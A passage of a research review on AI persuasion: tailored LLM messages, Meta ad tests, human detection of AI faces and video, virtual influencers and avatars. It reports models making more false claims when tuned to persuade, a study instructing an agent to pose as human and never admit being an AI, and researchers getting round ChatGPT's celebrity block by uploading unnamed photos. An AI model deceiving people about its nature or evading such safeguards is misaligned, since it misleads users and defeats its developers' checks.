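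Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar conclusion on two divisive American issues, immigration and the place of teachers' own views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position in one of four ways: a single general message, a single tailored message, a six-turn conversation that argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. The researchers had predicted that the effects would increase in that order. All four shifted attitudes, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the general message. Each of the two experiments had about 1,850 participants, enough to expect to detect differences of 2 points or more, so a smaller gain could have gone unnoticed.

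Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had enough participants to detect an effect of personalisation. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The team tested three kinds of personalisation. The simplest added the participant's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second trained the model further on conversations that included such personal information. The third used a reward model, a second AI system that picks the reply it predicts will most persuade the participant from several possible ones. The last two also used nine demographic and political facts about the participant, such as age and party.

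Across all methods, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that personalisation added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Untailored conversations moved people by 8.5 points, so tailoring increased the persuasive effect by about 5%. No single method added more than 1 point in any experiment. This is the best available estimate, and it rules out a large average effect for these models, issues and kinds of data.

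Even without a profile, a chatbot reads what the person types and answers their objections, so these experiments measure only what personal data adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. In the same experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a written message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. Responding to someone may persuade them more than knowing their age and party does, although a conversation also lasts longer and contains more arguments. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation.

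Comparisons that lack an untailored version can mislead researchers. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots tailored their answers to people's political preferences. When the team later analysed the conversations, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received untailored answers, and it did not confirm the apparent advantage.

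### What moved people more than tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues tested other ways of making the models persuasive, and most of them worked much better.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

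The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The common factor seems to be information. Models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. Instructions based on psychological techniques such as moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. This counts against tailoring, since moral reframing is a way of fitting an argument to its audience.

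When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a combination of settings chosen for maximum persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate. However, the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

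Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to newer models and found that it sharply reduced the persuasiveness of GPT-4.1 but slightly increased that of Claude and Grok. They mainly compared real campaign ads with chatbots that didn't tailor their messages to personal data. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants in total. In the first, conversations with four chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video.

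These figures look far larger than those of Hackenburg and colleagues partly because they measure how many people switched to support, while the earlier figures are average shifts on a 100-point scale. The comparison with the video is also uneven, since a seven-turn conversation takes more time and attention than a clip of 30 to 60 seconds. Even so, it shows that tailored messages now face strong competition, because an advertiser with no data about Ruth can use a chatbot that outperforms a campaign ad.

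An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found AI and humans about equally persuasive. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, though individual results varied widely. It covers studies up to May 2025, before the release of most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested. Only one of its twelve comparisons involved personalisation, with GPT-4 using personal data in the debates by Salvi and colleagues. The review therefore provides almost no evidence about tailoring, although writers often cite it in that debate.

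Commercial ads show a similar pattern. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between ads by an LLM and ads by human experts, written for people high in openness or neuroticism. Participants with the matching personality chose the LLM's ads 51.1% of the time, a tie. In a second study of 800 people, the ads used general appeals such as expert authority, popularity and scarcity, and participants preferred the LLM's ads 59.1% of the time.

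It's tempting to conclude that AI gains more from general appeals than from personalisation, but the studies don't test that. Both compare AI with human authors, and neither compares a tailored ad with an untailored one. The second also used pictures as well as text. Participants who correctly recognised an AI ad were less likely to choose it, by 21.2 percentage points. This could mean that recognition puts people off, or that people more readily suspect a machine when they dislike an ad. (Experiments with labels can separate the two by deciding at random who learns the origin.)

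### A field test on Meta

The experiments described so far took place in surveys or on researchers' own websites. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested tailored ads on Meta's platforms, where people scroll past whatever doesn't interest them. The ads promoted a Guardian travel article. As in most commercial advertising, the text was tailored to segments, in this case four British audiences: women, men, people aged 18 to 24, and people aged 55 and over.

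The researchers had three LLMs write 780 ads for twenty articles, then used GPT-4o to score them and pick the best for the live test. Some of the tailored ads had a different tone, such as a more energetic one for young people. Others added themes that weren't in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers. The rest emphasised details from the article that might appeal to the audience. Each audience also saw a general ad and a picture without text, and each ad reached between 482 and 816 people. The table gives the percentage who engaged, for instance by liking, sharing or commenting.

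| Audience | Picture only | General text | Tailored tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant overall effect. The only significant result within a particular group was that adapting the tone reduced engagement among older people. The tailored tone beat the general text by six points both among women and among young people, but a picture with no words did almost as well in both groups, which suggests that the general text was weak there.

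The test was too small to settle the question. With about 600 people per ad and engagement near 20%, chance can easily produce a gap of 4 percentage points between two equally good ads. The test would probably have missed a rise from 20% to 22%, which would matter to advertisers.

The researchers acknowledge a deeper problem with the tool they used. Meta's A/B test splits an audience into separate groups and shows each group a different ad. Within each group, Meta's delivery system still chooses who sees the ad, favouring people likely to respond to it, so the test only resembles a randomised experiment. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, criticise marketing researchers for treating such tests as true experiments.

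In a hypothetical campaign, keen runners click on 3% of the shoe ads they see and casual runners on 1%, whichever ad it is. Meta shows the Joan video mostly to keen runners, who make up 70% of its viewers but only 30% of the product shot's. The video gets a click rate of 2.4% and the product shot 1.6%, so Joan seems 50% more effective even though the two ads work equally well. This kind of error can also hide a real gain. Critics made the same objection to the 2017 Facebook experiments by Matz and colleagues. An advertiser can find out whether an ad changes behaviour at all by running a lift test, in which it withholds the campaign from a randomly chosen group and compares that group with everyone else.

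So the live test shows how tailored ads perform within Meta's system, which is what an advertiser pays for, but it can't show how the wording affected any individual. Tailoring did have an advantage on Meta's own measures, since in every audience at least one tailored ad cost less per engagement than the general text.

El Fraihi and colleagues also showed the ads to 800 people in a survey, 200 from each audience, and the answers repeatedly failed to predict behaviour. About 42% of men and of women, and 37% of young people, found the general ad the most appealing of the four versions with text, yet it had no significant lead in the live test. Older people preferred the ad with added themes, but thought others their age would like the tailored tone, which had done worst with their age group among the ads with text. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in charity conversations,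 where an agent's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing whether they gave.

The third part of the study found the clearest effects, which were on how Meta's software distributed the ads. The researchers ran the tailored ads again without specifying an audience and recorded whom Meta showed them to. When the ad was only a picture, 62.7% of the people it reached were men. With text in a tone meant for women, the share fell to 54.4%. Emphasising details meant for young people raised the share aged 18 to 24 from 40.9% to 49.1%. These shifts, given as "up to 8%" in the paper's abstract, are in percentage points.

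Tailoring the ad to older people backfired. They made up 14.1% of those who saw the picture alone, but only about 8% of those who saw an ad with a tone or themes meant for them. The researchers suggest that Meta's models had already predicted that older users would have little interest in the article, and that the tailored wording made the ad seem less relevant to everyone else without changing that prediction. The study didn't include an ad with general text for comparison, so some of the shifts may come from having any text at all. But the wording also mattered, because men made up 64.2% of those who saw the ad with a tone meant for men, almost ten points more than for the one meant for women. An advertiser can therefore steer an ad towards women without selecting "women" as the audience.

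### Why the results differ

Differences in what the studies compared explain a good part of their disagreement. Matz and colleagues found their most consistent effects when they compared matching ads with mismatched ones, which is the comparison most favourable to tailoring. Salvi and colleagues got their main figure by comparing GPT-4 with human debaters, so it combines the benefits of personal data and of using GPT-4. The experiments with the smallest gains compared tailored text with strong untailored text by the same model.

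Some of the findings only appear to conflict. The study by Argyle and colleagues was large enough to detect a gain of 2 points, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.43 points. Both can be right, because detecting the smaller gain takes about 22 times as many participants as detecting a gain of 2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as evidence that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways. If different voters had very different best arguments, a model given their politics and their reasons should have gained more than half a point. Another possible explanation is that the best arguments do differ but the models are bad at guessing them. Tappin and colleagues gained from targeting after measuring which messages worked for which people, and none of the LLMs in the simpler experiments had that information. The reward model used by Hackenburg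 and colleagues was trained on measured changes of opinion and still gained less than a point from personal data, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Tailoring may help more in advertising than in politics. A good fact about immigration is relevant to most people who care about the issue, but one traveller wants a planned tour of Rome and another wants to wander. This would fit the gain Matz and colleagues found for the weekend trip, though not their weak result for trainers.

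Targeting can be worthwhile even when it makes an ad only slightly more persuasive, as in the auction between the Harrow and meal-kit ads. An LLM can also write another version of an ad for almost nothing. Targeting is less likely to be worthwhile when the data is poor or expensive, or when a wrong guess puts people off, as it did in the first donation experiment.

### What remains untested

The models in these experiments had very little information about each person, typically a handful of demographic facts, one personality trait, or an opinion with a short explanation. A year of chatbot conversations with Ruth might reveal that her sister gave up running after an injury and that Ruth distrusts anything described as revolutionary. None of the studies above tested data of that kind. More data doesn't necessarily help. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it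 tended to add one trait after another to the ad instead of combining them, though that was a 2023 model.

The experiments that compared tailored with untailored messages used models from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at working out which arguments suit which people. But they may also write better untailored messages, in which case the gain from tailoring could stay small while both kinds of message become more persuasive.

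Another gap is the effect of tailoring over time. The conversations with Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots lasted minutes. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so one conversation can have a lasting effect, but we can't tell from this what happens when an assistant tailors its advice every day and the person comes to rely on it. The experiments also tailored only words. A persuader could adapt its face and voice as well, or respond to signals from the body, as *Sensed but Not Told* investigates.

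Most of the topics were political issues or products chosen by the researchers. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), some participants instead discussed a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. A persuader who knew about someone's savings, health and family would have information directly relevant to that decision, whereas a voter's age is not directly relevant to an argument about the minimum wage.

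## Photorealistic ads and presenters who do not exist

Ruth has little chance of telling from the video alone that Joan, the runner in her shoe ad, does not exist. In recent experiments, people who knew that some clips were AI-generated still distinguished real short videos from AI-generated ones with only about 52% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for still portraits varies far more, from 43% to 85%. This matters to sellers because, on one large ad network, AI-made pictures attracted more clicks than human-made ones only when they did not look AI-made.

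### Why a photograph counts as evidence

A photograph is evidence of a scene because light from the scene forms the image, so the picture depends on what was in front of the lens, whatever the photographer believed. The philosopher Kendall Walton illustrated this in 1984 with an explorer who reports a dinosaur in the jungle. If the explorer was hallucinating, his sketch will still show a dinosaur, but his photograph won't. Sellers could always mislead buyers by hiring actors or choosing a flattering angle, but staging a scene took money and accomplices.

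An image generator works from learned patterns and someone's instructions, so its pictures can have iconic authenticity (the right look) without indexical authenticity (a factual link to an event). The cost to the viewer depends on a ratio of two probabilities:

$$\text{evidential weight} = \frac{P(\text{footage} \mid \text{it happened})}{P(\text{footage} \mid \text{it did not happen})}$$

Suppose Fellside claims that its Harrow shoe is waterproof and publishes a video of a runner who crosses a stream and takes off a dry sock. Suppose also that 80% of companies with a waterproof shoe would publish such a video. When faking one took a film crew, perhaps 4% of companies with a leaky shoe would have done so, making companies with a waterproof shoe 20 times as likely to publish one. A viewer who started at even odds should then be about 95% confident in the claim. If AI makes faking cheaper and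 raises the 4% to 40%, the ratio falls to 2 and the viewer's confidence should fall to about 67%, even though the video looks the same. These figures are invented, but they show how cheaper fakes also hurt honest companies by making their real footage weaker evidence.

### Invented people, copied people and impossible products

Joan is an invented person, or "synthetic performer" under New York law. The experience she claims is false, but she doesn't impersonate anyone. A deepfake endorsement copies a real person's face or voice and exploits the trust that person has earned. In 2023 the actor Tom Hanks warned his followers about a dental-plan ad that used an AI version of him without his permission. In 2024 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that scammers were using deepfakes of well-known British television doctors to sell supposed remedies. Copying a likeness can also be legitimate.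 The clothing company H&M said in March 2025 that 30 models had agreed to let it create their "digital twins" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI influencer*).

The stream video would mislead buyers even if the runner were real, because they want to know what the shoe does. There is little evidence on how well viewers spot this kind of fake. In *Seeing is no longer Believing*, a student poster from Maastricht University, Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of about 52% for videos of product ads, much the same as guessing. Partly real footage is also hard to judge. Sarfraz and colleagues included clips in which software had extended a genuine shot beyond its original frame, and viewers identified 49% of these as AI-generated. For historical footage, the figure was 32%.

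### Telling generated faces from real ones

Much of the early alarm about synthetic faces came from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to produce faces and another to distinguish them from photographs, and each improves in response to the other. Nightingale and Farid reported in 2022 that people could hardly distinguish GAN faces from real ones and rated them as more trustworthy. In 2023 Miller and colleagues found that people judged some of these faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than photographs of real people, and named the effect AI hyperrealism. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes one proposed explanation, that GANs tend to produce faces close to the average, which seem familiar. In the paper's own test, ordinary viewers recognised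 only about 30% of faces from StyleGAN3, a 2021 GAN, as synthetic, while "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, managed 41%.

Newer generators don't always make more convincing faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed each of 524 people real photographs mixed with portraits from one of five generators. Participants then took a short lesson on visual flaws, either in AI faces generally or in those from the generator they were tested on. The table gives the percentage of single images they classified correctly. The first column of results shows ranges because the two groups' scores differed slightly before the lesson.

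| Generator | Before the lesson | After general lesson | After specific lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5–58.0 | 67.6 | 68.4 |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.1–65.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 70.0–72.8 | 77.3 | 83.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0–89.4 | 81.2 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1–82.0 | 75.7 | 93.9 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the high scores for the two newest generators to an overly polished style, which people notice without help. GANs leave smaller flaws, such as a malformed tooth. The lessons still worked five months later, but the most useful ones each covered a single generator, and someone looking at an ad doesn't know which generator made it. The general lesson made people worse at judging the Stable Diffusion set, because they began to mistake real photographs for fakes.

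*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* also found high accuracy, with 1,664 participants classifying 85% of portraits correctly. Those who looked for odd textures or a painting-like appearance did somewhat better. Both experiments took their real photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where many pictures are ordinary snapshots, so a polished look stands out. That look would probably be a much weaker clue in advertising, where photographers light and retouch real people too.

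Participants scored lowest in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also used ChatGPT and Flickr photographs, but they asked the model for an invented person who matched each photograph in pose, lighting and background, then adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of each synthetic picture to resemble its real counterpart. The 110 participants classified only 43% of the images correctly and recognised only about one in five synthetic faces as synthetic. The editing, which is basic enough for advertisers to do, may have removed the polish that helped viewers spot fakes in other studies. The researchers also told participants that a few obvious fakes were included as attention checks, which could have made the subtler ones look real by comparison. The study may also have used a different version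 of ChatGPT's image generator.

Kramer and colleagues then tested AI-generated images of 100 real celebrities. ChatGPT blocked requests that named a celebrity, so they uploaded photographs without names. This usually worked, but not for some people, including Tom Hanks. A new group of 115 participants classified 52% of the images correctly. Familiarity with a celebrity's face helped people recognise real photographs, with estimated accuracy rising from 59% at the lowest familiarity to 79% at the highest. It did not help them detect fakes, for which accuracy went from 34% to 29%. Placing two genuine, labelled photographs beside the suspect image raised detection of fakes to 56%. Looking up other pictures of a celebrity who seems to endorse something is therefore worthwhile, but many fakes will still go undetected.

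For pictures more generally, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people correctly identified 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of AI images of more specialised scenes. They recognised about 80% of real images in both cases.

Accuracy also varies widely between viewers. In *Human Factors*, accuracy on phones fell by 0.6 percentage points with each year of age. A thirty-year age gap therefore went with a difference of about 18 points on phones, compared with 7 on computers. Among phone users in their fifties, women scored almost 8 points lower than men. Ruth, who is 54 and uses Instagram on her phone, belongs to a group that did relatively badly. Software may be able to help her. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the best AI models that interpret images now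 beat young adults at this task, although young adults are better at judging how sure to be.

### Telling generated video from real video

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults everyday scenes, half of them real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, participants classified 62.5% correctly, close to the score of about 62% they had predicted before starting. But they overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgements were also more willing to share the clips. This is a correlation, and the study measured what people said they would share.

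Clips from some AI video generators are much harder to detect than clips from others. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers made 48,114 judgements of generated clips, and 60.3% were correct. They recognised 68.6% of clips from open-source generators as fake, but only 52.9% of those from closed-source providers. They correctly accepted 71.9% of the real videos.

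Companies and campaigners sometimes present such results in ways that make people look worse at spotting fakes than they are. Runway, which makes video generators, tested its Gen-4.5 model on 1,043 people and announced that over 90% could not reliably distinguish its output from real video. To count as reliable, a person had to get at least 15 of 20 answers right. Someone who judges 65% of clips correctly on average would do that only about a quarter of the time. The average accuracy, 57.1%, is more informative. The British consumer group Which? reported that 70% of people could not correctly identify all the real and fake videos it showed them. But a single mistake was enough to fail, so even if people judged each video correctly 90% of the time, about 65% of them would fail a ten-video test.

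It's hard to say whether viewers are better or worse at spotting fakes outside experiments. Ruth is scrolling through Instagram, and nobody has asked her to look for fakes, which should make her less likely to notice one. But she also has clues that experiments remove, such as the account's name and other people's comments. Xue and colleagues and Sarfraz and colleagues both played their clips without sound, so their results don't cover presenters who talk. Sound may not help much if the voice is cloned. Sarfraz and colleagues cite research by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

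Watching AI-generated video may also affect how people judge real footage. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), an experiment with 100 people, reports that realistic AI videos disrupted viewers' confidence in the authentic videos they saw afterwards.

### Click rates of AI-made image ads

Detecting AI-made images matters commercially only if people respond differently to pictures they think are artificial. The best field evidence comes from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites such as NBC News. In 2023 it gave advertisers a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) found 4,633 "sibling ads" from 202 advertisers. Sibling ads are ads that the same advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign, some with AI-made images and others with human-made ones.

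The AI-made ads had a click rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for the human-made ads. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared only ads from the same campaign, which suggests that campaigns with high click rates had shown more AI images. Among campaigns aimed at purchases, the researchers also found no significant difference in how often clicks led to a sale.

Five people then rated how artificial each image looked. They described about 47% of the AI images as likely or definitely human-made, and about 25% of the human-made images as likely or definitely AI-generated. Combining the ratings with the click data gives an estimate of how much an AI image changes the log odds of a click, compared with a human-made image that looks equally artificial:

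$$\Delta = 0.287 - 0.518\,a$$

Here $a$ runs from 0 for an image that looks definitely human-made to 1 for one that looks definitely AI-generated. When $a$ is 0, the odds of a click are about 33% higher for an AI image than for a human-made one. If the human-made image got 70 clicks in 10,000 showings, the AI image would get about 93. When $a$ is 1, the odds are about 21% lower for the AI image. The two effects cancel at 0.55. The average AI image scored 0.49, which is close to that point and consistent with AI images doing no better or worse overall.

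The researchers interpret this as aversion to AI, but they did not randomly assign how the images looked, so pictures that look artificial may have other faults that put people off. In the raw figures, human-made images that looked AI-generated had the lowest click rate, 0.55%, so people may dislike a certain look whether or not AI produced it. However, after controlling for features such as colour and contrast, the researchers found a larger penalty for AI images than for human-made ones. Taboola's software also affected who saw each ad, although the researchers think this matters less than it would on Meta.

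Viewers were often wrong about what AI images look like. They correctly associated strong, warm colours with AI, but they took attractive images and large faces as signs of human work. The AI images actually scored higher for attractiveness and tended to have larger faces. Both mistakes would make viewers more likely to take a close-up of Joan for human work.

Stable Diffusion 2 is now very old, but MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* describes a later version of the study that includes a small test of generators from 2024 and 2025. Their images were more convincing, though people still sometimes recognised them as artificial. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* reports a study of 21,000 consumers in which personalised AI video ads got higher click rates than both image ads and generic video. This result supports tailoring more than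 most text experiments do, but the researchers caution that novelty may explain some of the response.

### Virtual influencers

A virtual influencer is an invented presenter who appears in hundreds of posts, so followers get to know the character. According to Rijo, the modern form dates from April 2016, when an Instagram account called Miquela published its first post without explaining what she was. Two years later, a Los Angeles start-up revealed that it had created her as a product. Early characters required 3D artists, but an operator can now write a short biography, adapt an image model to a set of reference pictures so that the face stays the same, and have an LLM draft captions and replies.

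Such characters are less persuasive when they make claims about physical experience. Zhou, Yan and Jiang (2023), in *Making Sense?*, showed 200 people the profile of an influencer called Rico, and told some that she was human and others that she was virtual. People credited the virtual Rico with sight and hearing about as much as the human one, but less with touch, smell and taste. The researchers argue that this is because we understand other people's sensations by imagining our own, which is hard to do for a character without a body. Participants in a later experiment were less willing to buy a product when a virtual influencer described how it felt, smelled or tasted, and an ad test on a real shopping site gave the same result. The disadvantage shrank when the influencer described only how the product looked or sounded.

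This research addresses the second authenticity question, whether the speaker is a real person with the experience she claims. Except in the field test, the researchers told participants that the influencer was virtual. Joan's line about shoes that would get her home again is a claim about bodily experience, and Ruth would probably discount it if she knew Joan was not a real person. As long as Ruth believes Joan is a real runner, she has no such reason to discount the claim.

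Realism may be a disadvantage for a character people know to be artificial. MediaCat's *Influencer study* summarises an experiment by Venciute and colleagues, who showed each person, at random, a cartoon-like virtual influencer, a human-like one or a real person from a stock photograph. Brand attitudes were similar in all three groups. The cartoon-like influencer did better than the human-like one on engagement and purchase intention, and about as well as the real person, particularly for digital products. The researchers conclude that people prefer either a real human or something plainly artificial.

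MediaCat gives no sample size. The participants filled in a questionnaire after seeing one sponsored post, so the experiment can't show what happens to sales. Source credibility is the only measure that bears on authenticity, and it relates mostly to the third question, whether the speaker means what she says. In the detection experiments, participants judge whether a scene happened or a face belongs to a real person. None of these studies tests the fourth question, whether viewers suspect that someone composed the message for them.

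### Current practice and public backlash

In June 2026 The Guardian reported that companies were using AI to generate supposedly real customer experiences without telling viewers that the customers were invented, according to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026). Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes seven accounts that sold supposedly handmade goods through characters with different life stories. Some of the characters appeared to be AI-generated, and the accounts' videos had hundreds of thousands of views.

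The best-known controversies concern characters known to be artificial. Calvin Klein apologised in May 2019 for an ad in which Miquela kissed the model Bella Hadid, after critics accused the company of exploiting same-sex attraction for publicity. Shudu, a "digital supermodel" who appears as a Black woman, drew criticism because her creator is a white man. Of the three, only the virtual influencer Ling was criticised for claiming an experience she could not have had. When she endorsed a Gucci lipstick by describing how it felt, Zhou and colleagues write, consumers doubted that she could feel anything.

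These cases can't show how the public feels about synthetic presenters in general, because people complain only about the ones they notice. An August 2025 Guess ad in *Vogue* disclosed its AI-generated model only in small print, and a reader who missed the print had little reason to object. The Taboola results suggest that advertisers can avoid much of the negative response by making the image look human-made. But those results come from clicks on ads whose origin viewers never learned, so they don't show how customers would react if they later discovered that the woman recommending a product was AI-generated.

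## Avatars that converse and adapt their appearance

Joan, the invented runner in Ruth's shoe ad, can only speak her scripted lines. An embodied agent with Joan's face could also answer Ruth's questions, and a company could change her appearance for each customer. In a 2026 experiment at the MIT Media Lab, people who had talked to an avatar chose products with less packaging more often than people who had typed to a chatbot. A smaller experiment found no advantage for the avatar. The evidence that tailoring an avatar to its viewer helps is mostly older, and later studies have only partly confirmed it.

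### What a face and a voice add

*Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024) describes a fairly typical agent, a health coach whom people met in a virtual living room. Software transcribed the participant's speech and passed the text to GPT-4, which wrote a reply. A synthetic voice read the reply aloud while the avatar's lips moved roughly in time and its gaze followed the participant.

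Developers can replace each of these parts separately. To turn the coach from Jack into Jane, the researchers changed the voice, the body and the name in the instructions, but kept the same language model. Developers can therefore choose an agent's apparent age, sex and accent, but people may still infer from them what the speaker knows or has lived through. The researchers encouraged such inferences by instructing the model to share stories about itself as if it were human and never to say that it was an AI.

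Speech also changes the timing of a conversation. Ruth can skim a chatbot's message or answer it an hour later, but a long silence after a spoken question is awkward. Early voice agents handled turn-taking badly because they waited for the person to stop talking and then ran each step in order. Newer systems listen and speak at the same time. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, copes with interruptions and with murmurs such as "mm-hm" (Hamada and Gu, 2026, *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*).

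Social presence is the feeling of being psychologically connected to the person or agent one is talking to. On a five-point scale, the 40 people who met Lim and colleagues' coach in virtual reality rated social presence at 3.16 on average, compared with 2.81 for the 20 people who typed to a text version. They also had a stronger sense of being in the same place as the coach (3.49 against 2.58). The headset probably explains some of these differences, since the text group didn't wear one. A person can also feel that an agent is present without being persuaded by it.

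### The MIT Media Lab experiment

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups of 94 to 100 people. Four groups each talked aloud with a different avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations were about sustainable shopping and lasted at least five minutes. All five agents had the same facts about packaging but framed them differently.

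Before and afterwards, participants chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories (fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap). One product in each pair had less packaging, and a person's score was the number of times they picked that product. Scores rose by 0.57 even in the group that had talked to nobody, perhaps because people had become familiar with the task or had guessed its purpose. The table shows how much higher the other groups scored than that group, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The paper labels these differences β, but they are numbers of products out of four, not standard deviations.

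| Agent | Straight after the conversation | About two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) | +0.45 (−0.02 to 0.92) |
| Beluga whale | +0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) | +0.66 (0.22 to 1.10) |
| Emma Watson | +0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | +0.29 (−0.18 to 0.76) |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) | +0.26 (−0.24 to 0.76) |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.50 to 0.40) |

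Immediately after the conversation, all four avatars raised the score by roughly one extra low-packaging choice for every two people, with no significant differences between them. The text chatbot had no measurable effect.

The fairest test of embodiment compares the unnamed woman with the chatbot, because both had an ordinary persona and parallel instructions. The woman's advantage was 0.40 products (interval 0.10 to 0.67). This doesn't show that her face made the difference, because people also heard her and spoke to her, whereas they read the chatbot's messages and typed replies. The voice alone might account for the whole result. Her face was also a still image, which the researchers had stylised to avoid the unease that almost-human characters can cause. The software differed too: Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, and a service from the voice company ElevenLabs ran the spoken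 conversations.

The chatbot's score of zero is odd, given that text conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues moved political attitudes by 8.5 points. The MIT chatbot probably scored zero because it had instructions to hold a neutral, everyday conversation. An avatar that outperforms it might not outperform a chatbot designed to persuade.

Participants also neither paid for the products they chose nor received them, and they had just spent several minutes hearing about packaging. Some may have picked the refill pouch because they knew the researchers wanted them to, and a spoken conversation could make that pressure stronger. No agent significantly changed how much of a study bonus participants pledged to a climate cause, and none changed their support for climate policy. Only the whale improved general environmental attitudes compared with no conversation, by 0.36 points on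 a seven-point scale.

About half the participants, 287 people, returned two months later. By then, only the whale group was still clearly ahead of the group that had no conversation. Its lead over the average of the other avatars was 0.33 products, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.66, so the result doesn't establish that the whale was the best persuader. With about 48 people left in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Participants could talk to the same agent again in August, between the two tests, so the follow-up can't show how long the effect of a single conversation lasts.

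### What a famous face added

Fame made little difference in this experiment. The Thunberg group chose 0.21 more low-packaging products than the group that talked to the unnamed woman, and the Watson group chose 0.08 more. Chance could easily produce differences this small. The study was large enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so a modest celebrity advantage may still exist.

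Participants learned beforehand that the celebrity avatars were AI simulations and that neither woman had endorsed them. This probably matters a great deal, since a celebrity endorsement normally carries weight because a real person has put her reputation behind a claim. In Grayson and Martinec's terms, the simulated Watson had iconic authenticity because she looked and sounded like the real one, but participants knew that she lacked indexical authenticity, a factual link to the real Watson. A deepfake such as the dental ad that copied Tom Hanks also falsely implies that link. The experiment therefore suggests that honest advertisers gain little from a celebrity avatar disclosed as a simulation, but it provides no evidence about what fraudsters gain by passing one off as real.

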